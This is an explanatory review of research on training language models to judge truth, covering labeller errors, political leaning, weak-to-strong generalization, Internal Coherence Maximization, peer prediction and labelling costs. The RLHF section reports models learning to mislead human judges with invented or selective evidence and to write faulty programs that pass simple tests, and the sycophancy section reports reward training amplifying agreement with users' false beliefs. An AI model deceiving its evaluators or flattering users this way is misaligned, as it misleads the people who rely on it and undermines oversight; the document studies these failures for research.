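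Signs of a reliable source made little difference either. *Believe It or Not* rewrote the false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model believed all three versions about equally. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also changed the documents in other ways.

A tag can also change what a model writes without much changing what it believes. In the main experiments, each document opened with a meaningless marker that the model was not trained to predict. The marker made the model much less likely to bring up the false statement in unrelated conversations, but left its belief in the statement largely intact. A developer who tests labelled training only by reading what the model writes after "Rated true" could therefore miss falsehoods that the model still relies on elsewhere.

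### Labels in a prompt

Models handle labels much better when the labels are in the prompt. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on sources while leaving the evidence unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models followed the labels in adjusting how confident they were and whether they searched for more evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise found that when each definition appeared directly before its question, the model learned to use definitions with the good tag and ignore those with the bad one.

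In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less preferred source could reverse that preference. A developer with a limited number of labels may get more use from showing them to the model alongside the evidence than from training on them, although this helps only with sources and claims that somebody has labelled.

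### Source tags in large training runs

Developers have tested other kinds of tags on a much larger scale. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that starts each document with the name of its source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. The last 10 per cent uses plain documents, because a model trained only on tagged text does worse when users leave out the tag. Training with truth labels would probably need a similar final stage.

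Including website addresses in training documents can make training considerably more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched the average score on nine tasks of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Topic and quality labels brought no noticeable gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help, but only if they are fine-grained. A scale of six verdicts may therefore be too coarse to speed up training, though these experiments measured general ability and not whether a model could tell true claims from false ones. Tags can also make models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages.

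Nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of this method on text that people have labelled for truth. Another problem is that the labelled text would be a very small share of the training data. Otero had in mind roughly three million labelled sentences of 30 tokens each for one language and region. That is 90 million tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a training run of 100 billion. A developer could concentrate the labelled sentences in a later round of training, then test the model on claims about subjects that none of the labelled text covers. The developer could compare its results with those of models trained the same way on shuffled labels and on no labels.

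## Errors and political leanings learned from labellers

Wherever labellers are wrong, training on their verdicts favours a model that imitates them over one that judges truth, as in the vault example. The harm depends on the kind of mistake, because a model can copy a mistake only if it can predict when labellers will make it. It may easily predict that labellers will accept a popular misconception, but not that a tired labeller will click the wrong button.

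### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose labellers mark 1,000 claims true or false and get 200 wrong. In one dataset, the mistakes are random. In another, the labellers wrongly believe that a certain medicine is dangerous, so they get all 200 claims about it wrong and the other 800 right. A model has enough evidence to work out the truth of every claim, and training makes it the best possible predictor of the labels.

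| | Random errors | Errors about the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Model's match with new labels from the same people | 80% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy against the truth | 100% | 80% |

A test against the labellers' own verdicts would again favour the wrong model.

A short calculation shows why random errors do so little damage. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, given everything the model knows, and let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong at random. The probability that the label says "true" is

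$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.5 + (1-2e)(p-0.5)$$

As long as $e$ is below 0.5, $q$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is, so the best verdict stays the same. But the model becomes less confident. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. A developer who knows $e$ can convert this back to 0.9.

The main drawback of majority voting is that training needs more labels. If each labeller is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine labellers is right 98 per cent of the time. If each is wrong 40 per cent of the time, it takes about 100 labellers to do as well.

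Shared errors change the verdict itself. Suppose labellers reject a fraction $a$ of the true claims on some subject and accept a fraction $b$ of the false ones, with $a + b$ below 1. They will probably mark a claim true only if

$$p > \frac{0.5 - b}{1 - a - b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the labellers are suspicious, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, it rises to 0.8, and a model trained on their labels will call a claim false even when it has a 70 per cent chance of being true. More labels from the same people only make the model learn the wrong threshold more precisely. Correcting the threshold requires labels from people who don't share the bias, or a better source of truth. Fact-checkers can agree closely and still share an error.

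### Truthfulness training and political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found an unexpected political leaning in reward models trained to score true answers or statements above false ones. Reward models score text, and developers normally use them to guide a chatbot's training. The researchers trained theirs on TruthfulQA, FEVER, the science questions in SciQ, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

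The researchers searched for political content by keyword, checked the results by hand, and removed what they found, which was about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets. They then trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset and had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

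One possible explanation is that some political content escaped the search, although a second check with GPT-3.5 also found very little. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) gives another reason to doubt this. It found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a political questionnaire, but it made no particular difference whether the fine-tuning data was political.

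Style might also explain the leaning, since false statements and right-leaning ones might be worded in similar ways. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar leaning when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models.

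The left lean could come from the political statements used in the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of them, with instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length. If its left-leaning statements were more accurate or more natural, many models would rate them higher. All 12 combinations used the same pairs, so the 11 matching results are not independent.

The leaning could also reflect a real correlation between left-leaning positions and facts. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that honest models must contradict claims that are more common on the far right, such as denials of climate change. The essay presents no new data and cites Fulay and colleagues in support. But Fulay and colleagues' results by topic fit the argument poorly. Their regression for the truth-trained models implies that left-leaning statements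 received rewards 0.23 higher on labour unions, where values matter a great deal, and only 0.07 higher on climate change. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher. The leaning on climate change stood out much more in ordinary reward models, which learn from people's preferences.

Another possibility is that Pythia already had the leaning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it examined, and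 a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in the data and those of the models. The pattern was already present in a model that had only been pretrained. Hagendorff, by contrast, attributes the leaning mainly to later training.

Politics may also be an unusually easy pattern for a model to find. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on LIAR statements labelled separately for truth and political stance, with no correlation between the two. The methods received no truth labels for these statements, and most of them sorted the statements by politics, even with a prompt about factual correctness.

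Nobody appears to have repeated Fulay and colleagues' experiment directly. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, did find that larger models lean further left on a questionnaire for German voters, so the effect of size is not specific to truthfulness training. A new version of the experiment could separate the explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Informative result |
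|---|---|
| Search the training data again with broader definitions of politics | If removing more items ends the leaning, leftover content caused it |
| Rewrite true and false training items in the same style | If the leaning disappears, style caused it |
| Have people on the left and right write the political statements | If the leaning disappears, GPT-3.5's writing caused it |
| Compare only statements that fact-checkers find equally accurate | If the leaning disappears, it reflected factual content |
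| Shuffle the truth labels and try several base models | If the leaning survives shuffling but varies with the base model, it came from pretraining |

A cleaner way to detect a learned bias is to keep the claim the same and change one detail about the speaker. *From Leniency to Suspicion* did this with PolitiFact claims and invented social-media profiles. After training with the open Tülu 3 recipe, two models became slightly more likely to doubt a claim if the poster was, for example, a line cook instead of an accountant. The change was less than one percentage point, and Meta's training of the same base model did not produce it. All the models got better at telling true claims from false ones, so better overall accuracy doesn't rule out a new bias.

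### Training on human approval

A classifier can copy labellers' mistakes, but a chatbot trained on people's approval can also learn to write answers that lead people to make such mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict how people would rate or compare answers, and its scores are used as rewards to train the chatbot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on users' general preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model of about the same size wrote programs. Its reward depended on whether the programs passed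 two very simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
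|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, but they became better at defending wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the judges' own tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward had caused the problem. A probe that almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model did little better than guessing on these flaws.

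Three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so the result applies more clearly to hurried ratings than to verdicts that fact-checkers have researched. The models are also old and small.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small bias among labellers. In their idealised version of RLHF, the probability of an answer $y$ after training is

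$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 60 per cent of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections have another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$. The model then agrees 68 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 4 and 92 per cent when it is 8. A classifier trained on the same comparisons would learn only the 60 per cent preference.

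To find out how common such a bias is, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score answers to factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged the model's answer. For 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those prompts and made the chosen answers more truthful on the rest. The researchers suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because a rater who holds the misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it.

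Telling the model about the labeller's bias during training might help. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model check users' answers to simple sums and often rewarded it for accepting wrong ones. In one version, each prompt stated how easily an imaginary evaluator would accept a wrong answer. When the researchers later described an evaluator who would never accept one, the model accepted 22 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 48 per cent after training without the descriptions. Shuffled descriptions didn't help. However, three of the nine training runs failed.

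In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles. Naming each article's slant during training and then asking for unbiased writing raised the share of even-handed responses from 50 to 65 per cent, still below the original model's 82 per cent. A developer could try the same method with the separate scores of Ad Fontes Media's left, centre and right analysts, although it may not undo all the harm from biased labels.

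### When a model outperforms its labellers

A model can nevertheless become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

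$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeller}}$$

If the labeller scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that most resembles training on human approval.

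The students still copied some mistakes. When the gap between labeller and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the labeller's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The researchers changed the loss to reward a student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they differed from the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

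Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of error at the same label accuracy, as in the two invented datasets above. They trained student probes on a model's activations for science questions. The students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly more accurate when the errors came from a weaker probe that the students could reproduce exactly.

In an extreme version, the researchers added the labeller's verdict to every question, so that the student could repeat it. Average recovery fell from about 20 per cent to almost nothing. The change to the loss raised recovery to only 5 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent on the original tasks.

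Later theory supports this explanation. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student's gain over its labeller corresponds to how far the student fails to fit the labels. The student also benefits if it and the labeller know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that improves from 60 to 75 per cent accuracy by learning from a labeller that is right 70 per cent of the time. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate labeller isn't always the best one to learn from.

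*Trust Functions* (2026) points out that even successful students generally remain worse than models trained on correct labels. Wrong labels given with high confidence are especially harmful when the new examples differ from the training data.

Human mistakes may be harder to filter out than those of a small model. The strong models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no special practice at imitating small models, but pretraining gives every language model extensive practice at predicting what people write. A strong model could plausibly correct a labeller's slips or use knowledge that the labeller lacks. But if labellers share a misconception that also appears throughout the pretraining text, ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to reproduce it. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having eight- and nine-year-olds label the training data for the strongest models.

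## Labels made by models instead of people

To avoid human labellers' mistakes or the cost of paying them, a developer can ask a strong language model to assign the truth labels. These labels are useful only if they usually match those of a careful person. Two studies from 2026 measured how often the two matched and found rates of 90.3 per cent and 75.7 per cent.

### How often models and people agree

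The higher figure comes from Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*. They collected 800 claims that reviewers had made about papers at two AI conferences, such as that a paper leaves out a comparison. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the authors' replies and labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. The final labels for 300 of the claims matched the consensus of two human annotators 90.3 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "partially supported", and only three of the 300 labels were "supported" where the humans chose "not supported", or the reverse.

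However, the two models disagreed on 40 per cent of the 800 claims, and a person settled the final labels for those. GPT-5-mini alone matched the final label on about 80 per cent of claims and Claude on 77 per cent. These figures may be too high, because they count every label on which the two models agreed as correct.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna judge claims from biographies written by a small model. On 109 English claims, it agreed with human annotators 75.7 per cent of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88.1 per cent. On 71 German claims, the gap was only about 3 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few claims, taken from eight biographies in each language.

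The tasks differ mainly in the evidence available. In the peer-review study, the answer was usually somewhere in the authors' reply, which the models were given. Someone checking a biography has to know the facts of the person's life or look them up. The annotators had web access, but the study doesn't mention giving the model any. People also agree more when they share the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three sets of human labels agreed on 94 per cent of 50 claims when the later annotators received the passage used for the first judgement.

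Changing the evidence can change the label. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues repeated the labelling using the paper as evidence instead of the authors' reply. They used the same two models, and a human again settled disagreements. The new labels matched the old ones on only 22 per cent of claims. The paper often lacked enough information to settle a point that its authors had conceded or disputed in their reply.

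Some models agree with a person about as often as another person does. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models agreed with one annotator on 80 to 90 per cent of claims, and two annotators agreed on 88 per cent of a smaller set. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims the annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

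Models may reject claims too often in general. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that annotators who agreed with each other confirmed 97 per cent of one automatic checker's "supported" labels but only 65 per cent of its "unsupported" ones. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a model and human experts agreed least on claims that the model had labelled refuted, because it is easy to confuse evidence that contradicts a claim with evidence that does not mention it. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to reject too many claims.

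### Training on a model's own confidence

Imperfect model-made labels can still improve what a model writes. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had Llama models write several biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. The researchers then trained the models to prefer biographies with higher average scores. In a second version, a program scored the claims by checking them against Wikipedia.

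Training on the confidence scores raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2's new biographies from 70.1 to 84.6 per cent, and training on the Wikipedia checks raised it to 89.5 per cent. The confidence scores cut the false claims in the average biography from about five to two, but also slightly reduced the number of correct ones. The Wikipedia checks raised the number of correct claims from 12 to 17. The program that made the Wikipedia labels also graded the results, which could have exaggerated the gain, but human raters found a similar gain for Llama 1, from 58 to 85 per cent. Nobody labelled claims by hand for the training, though the Wikipedia checks relied on articles written by human editors.

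### Internal Coherence Maximization

A model can also label its own answers. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed having a copy of a model judge the model's answers, but suspected that the model would mostly learn a style that looked truthful to itself. The post gave no results.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that judges a whole set of labels together instead of one answer at a time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for labels that fit one another according to the model, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels is

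$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The sum measures "mutual predictability", which is high when the model can guess each label from the others. $I$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$, which normally starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues explain the score with four statements about harmlessness, and the same reasoning works for truth. The example here uses four claims: that the capital of Australia is Sydney, that it is Canberra, that the capital of Canada is Toronto, and that it is Ottawa. Suppose exactly one claim about each country must be true. The probabilities below are invented.

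| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −12 |

The correct labels have the best score of the three consistent sets. Calling everything true scores even better, because the model can easily guess a fourth "true" after three others, and the penalty for two contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

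1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label. Claims that could contradict existing labels are more likely to come up.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the best score.
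5. Keep the changes if they raise the total score. If they lower it, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from getting stuck with poor early labels. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the first iteration and a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth. In one test where all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

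ICM could label claims by what people commonly believe instead of by what is true, as in the second row of the table. Many people believe that Sydney and Toronto are capitals, so labeling all four claims by common belief is also coherent. ICM selects the correct labels only if truth is easier for the model to predict than common belief.

### What ICM achieved

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on different labels and measured their accuracy on new examples. The maths results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the TruthfulQA and helpfulness results come from one with 70 billion.

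| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is the answer correct? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | – |
| Is the maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | – |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

On TruthfulQA, ICM did about as well as correct labels and much better than labels from GPT-4o, a more heavily trained model. An older method that relied on consistency alone reached only 63 per cent. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ICM did somewhat worse than correct labels, so it seems to need a model that already knows the subject well. Style also predicts many of TruthfulQA's labels, so part of ICM's 90.9 per cent may come from labelling answers by style.

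ICM beat crowd labels by only 2.5 points, and on helpfulness rather than truth. Each training example had a label from one crowd worker, while the test used the majority view of four people. When the researchers trained Claude 4 Sonnet to score chatbot replies, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did better than 512 human labels but, on average, worse than 5,000 human labels.

The blog posts are the clearest case of a model doing better than people. Five annotators guessed the author's gender correctly on about 60 per cent of test examples, while the model trained with ICM was right on about 80 per cent. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on the annotators. ICM can therefore bring out an ability that the available human labels would not have taught.

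The researchers also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They pretended to like poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Some fact-checking rules could cause a similar problem. A model that understands "true" may still not guess that PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, unless someone tells it.

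### When truth is not the easiest pattern to find

ICM's test sets suited it well. In such sets, about half of the examples are typically correct, every question has an answer, and there are few patterns other than correctness that the labels could follow. In February 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested related methods, but not ICM itself, on data without these advantages. In the method closest to ICM, a model labels some examples, then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute.

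On LIAR, most of the methods sorted statements by politics even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The only exceptions combined many probes. When the prompt asked for political stance instead, every method found it. Most methods therefore failed to find truth because politics was easier to find in the data.

In a maths test, stronger distractions affected accuracy more. The methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a note that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Fact-checked claims come with many of the stronger distractions, including the speaker's party and other people's opinions.

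The proportion of correct examples in the training data also mattered. Two kinds of label-free probe got much worse when all the maths solutions were correct, but did as well as on balanced data, or better, when all were incorrect. The researchers could not explain why. Most claims that fact-checkers examine are false, but this result is too poorly understood to be a good reason to expect the probes to work well on them.

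Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political statements about what ought to happen, which have no factual answer. A good method would give the political statements middling scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were nearly as confident about the political statements as about the maths. They would tend to score Otero's statement about carbon emissions, which she rated 3, as clearly true or clearly false.

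### Human labels for easy claims only

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a compromise that uses human labels only where people are reliable. The developer trains a model on easy claims and hopes it will apply what it learns to claims that people can't judge well. Unlike label-free training, this method doesn't depend on how many of the hard claims are true, because the model never trains on them.

Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, which anybody can label, and applied it to harder material. On LIAR, the probe's outputs still tracked politics more closely than truth. Adding several other easy datasets made little difference in an early test on maths. Combining easy labels with label-free training helped in some tests, but not reliably.

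Comparing two numbers has little in common with checking a politician's claim, so a developer could reasonably choose easy claims that are more similar to the hard ones. That may still not be enough, since Poulis and colleagues' probes transferred poorly from statements about two cities to statements about five cities.

Training on easy claims also doesn't solve the problem in the vault example, because common opinion is right about nearly all of them. Adding a few popular misconceptions with well-established answers would make it harder for a model to fit the training data by following common opinion.

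### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards people for informative answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the predictor, estimates how probable each answer is. An answer $A_s$ earns a high score if reading it helps the predictor to anticipate the other answers:

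$$\text{score}(A_s) = \sum_t \big[\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)\big]$$

If reading one answer raises the predicted probability of another from 0.1 to 0.3, the first answer scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who doesn't understand it is unlikely to guess the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same expectations, no model can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. If their expectations differ, roughly the same result holds as long as there are enough models and predictors.

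In their main experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using questions from 85 subjects and no truth labels. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can repair a dishonest model than that it can improve an honest one.

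The proof concerns honesty, meaning that a model reports what it believes. A model that believes a popular misconception is honest in this sense when it repeats it. If the other models share the misconception, repeating it may also help predict their answers. The main proofs also do not cover models that coordinate their false answers.

### Confidence scores without labels

A developer can also read a truth score from the probabilities that a model gives to a claim. Srey and colleagues put the claim after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and then after the same phrase with "false". If the claim is more probable after "true", the model treats that as evidence for it. This is the ratio that a model trained on "Rated true" and "Rated false" documents would learn, but here the phrases have only their ordinary meaning and no extra training takes place:

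$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{“true”}) - \log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{“false”})}{\text{length of the claim}}\right)$$

The researchers averaged the difference over five wordings and tested the score on 48,680 simple statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its average calibration error was 0.115, the lowest of the methods they compared. The score ranked true statements above false ones about as well as asking the model to choose between "true" and "false" did (average AUROC of 0.689 against 0.694).

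The average doesn't show the large differences between languages. AUROC was 0.78 in English but only about 0.6 in Hindi and Thai. Calibration looked best in Hindi and Thai, but this was partly because the scores stayed close to 0.5.

The score also assumes that half of the claims are true. When the researchers changed the proportion of false claims to as much as 90 per cent, the calibration error rose to about 0.4. Giving the method the correct proportion reduced the error to as little as 0.04 without retraining. A modest sample of human labels would be enough to estimate that proportion.

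Srey and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give Hindi statements the same evidence scores as their English translations. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71 without any Hindi truth labels, which is some evidence against Otero's expectation that every language would need its own labels. The method needs translations, and it helps only with statements the model can already judge in English. For example, the model may have no useful English score for a rumour about a local election in India.

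### What people still have to do

Someone still has to define the task for ICM by describing what the labels mean and giving a rule for contradictions, and either can be wrong. The rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question can't both be true, but "Paris" and "the capital of France" can both correctly answer the same question. For graded labels, people would also have to decide what separates Half True from Mostly True. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles a chatbot should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

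People also have to choose the claims and either remove those that have no factual answer or label them separately. For new events, they may also have to find the evidence, because even perfectly coherent labels for election-night rumours would not show whether a voting machine had failed.

The results need checking against human labels or another reliable source, because labels sorted by politics can be as coherent as labels sorted by truth. Some label-free methods also don't show which of their two groups is the true one. Canavan and colleagues had to use correct labels to decide which direction meant "true" for several of their probes.

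## How much human labelling is needed, at first and over time

In Ad Fontes Media's essay, Otero estimated that a useful dataset would need a few million labels for each language and region. Saju and colleagues cite an estimate that fact-checkers worldwide complete about 110,000 checks a year across all languages. At that rate, three million would take about 27 years. Labelling a sentence can be much quicker than publishing a fact-check, but a small organisation could still only hope to produce a few thousand labels rather than millions.

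### What the labels have to teach

Most of the measured gains came from datasets far smaller than the one Otero proposed. Models that learned to grade their own answers gained almost as much from 1,000 examples as from 20,000, and a few hundred labelled claims helped a small model judge health questions. These experiments used far fewer than a million labels and mostly concerned settled questions, so we can't tell from them what a dataset of that size would add.

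The number of human labels needed depends on what the model has to learn from them. If it has to learn a task, such as comparing a claim with a document, the same skill applies to every claim, so each new example teaches it less than the one before. A few thousand examples may be plenty.

Teaching a model a truth scale takes even fewer labels if it can already rank claims from less to more true. For PolitiFact's six verdicts, the developer only has to find where the five boundaries between them fall on the model's scores. A hundred labelled claims per verdict would probably be enough to place them roughly. More labels would help less than expected in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers disagree.

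Teaching a model new facts takes many more labels. A model that learns facts from labels needs at least one label per fact, so the total keeps growing as news arrives. Even a few million labels could be too few for a classifier that sees only the claim and is supposed to know about every current story. Supplying evidence gives a model facts with fewer labels, and on AVeriTeC it raised a small model's accuracy by 24 points without any fine-tuning.

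Variety also matters. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained models to judge whether mathematical proofs are correct, using 20,904 labelled proofs. They then retrained a model on less varied data:

| Training data | Share of proofs kept | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs written by fewer language models | 39% | 2.7 points |
| Problems from fewer sources | 44% | 3.9 points |
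| Proofs produced with fewer kinds of prompt | 32% | 6.9 points |

Removing more than half of the data lowered performance by only 3 to 7 points, and the size of the drop did not depend solely on how many proofs were removed. Yang and colleagues also tested another model, built from the same base as theirs but trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. It gained 11 points on proofs from its own collection but lost 7 points on proofs from theirs, while their model of the same size gained about 5 points on both. Training on a small set of labels can therefore improve a model on proofs from one source while making it worse on proofs from others.

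### What one label costs

A professional fact-check can take several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). If we assume five hours of work at $50 an hour, one verdict costs $250.

Crowd labels are much cheaper. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) paid 34 workers the equivalent of $15 an hour to sort 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, with three workers labelling each post. At that wage, a three-minute judgement costs 75 cents and three of them cost $2.25, before the platform's fees. But those workers sorted posts into categories such as satire and conspiracy, which takes no research. Truth labels usually require research, and if seven workers each spend ten minutes searching for evidence, the label costs $17.50.

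Proofs fall between the two. Four undergraduates spent about 90 hours labelling 864 proofs for Yang and colleagues, or just over six minutes per proof. Two of them judged each proof, and a third settled disagreements.

The three million labels Otero had in mind would cost about $7 million at $2.25 each and $750 million at $250 each.

### Choosing which claims to label

Active learning is a way to get more from each label. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set, has it judge many unlabelled claims, and asks people to label the ones it judges with the least confidence. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process, so people spend little time on claims the model already judges well.

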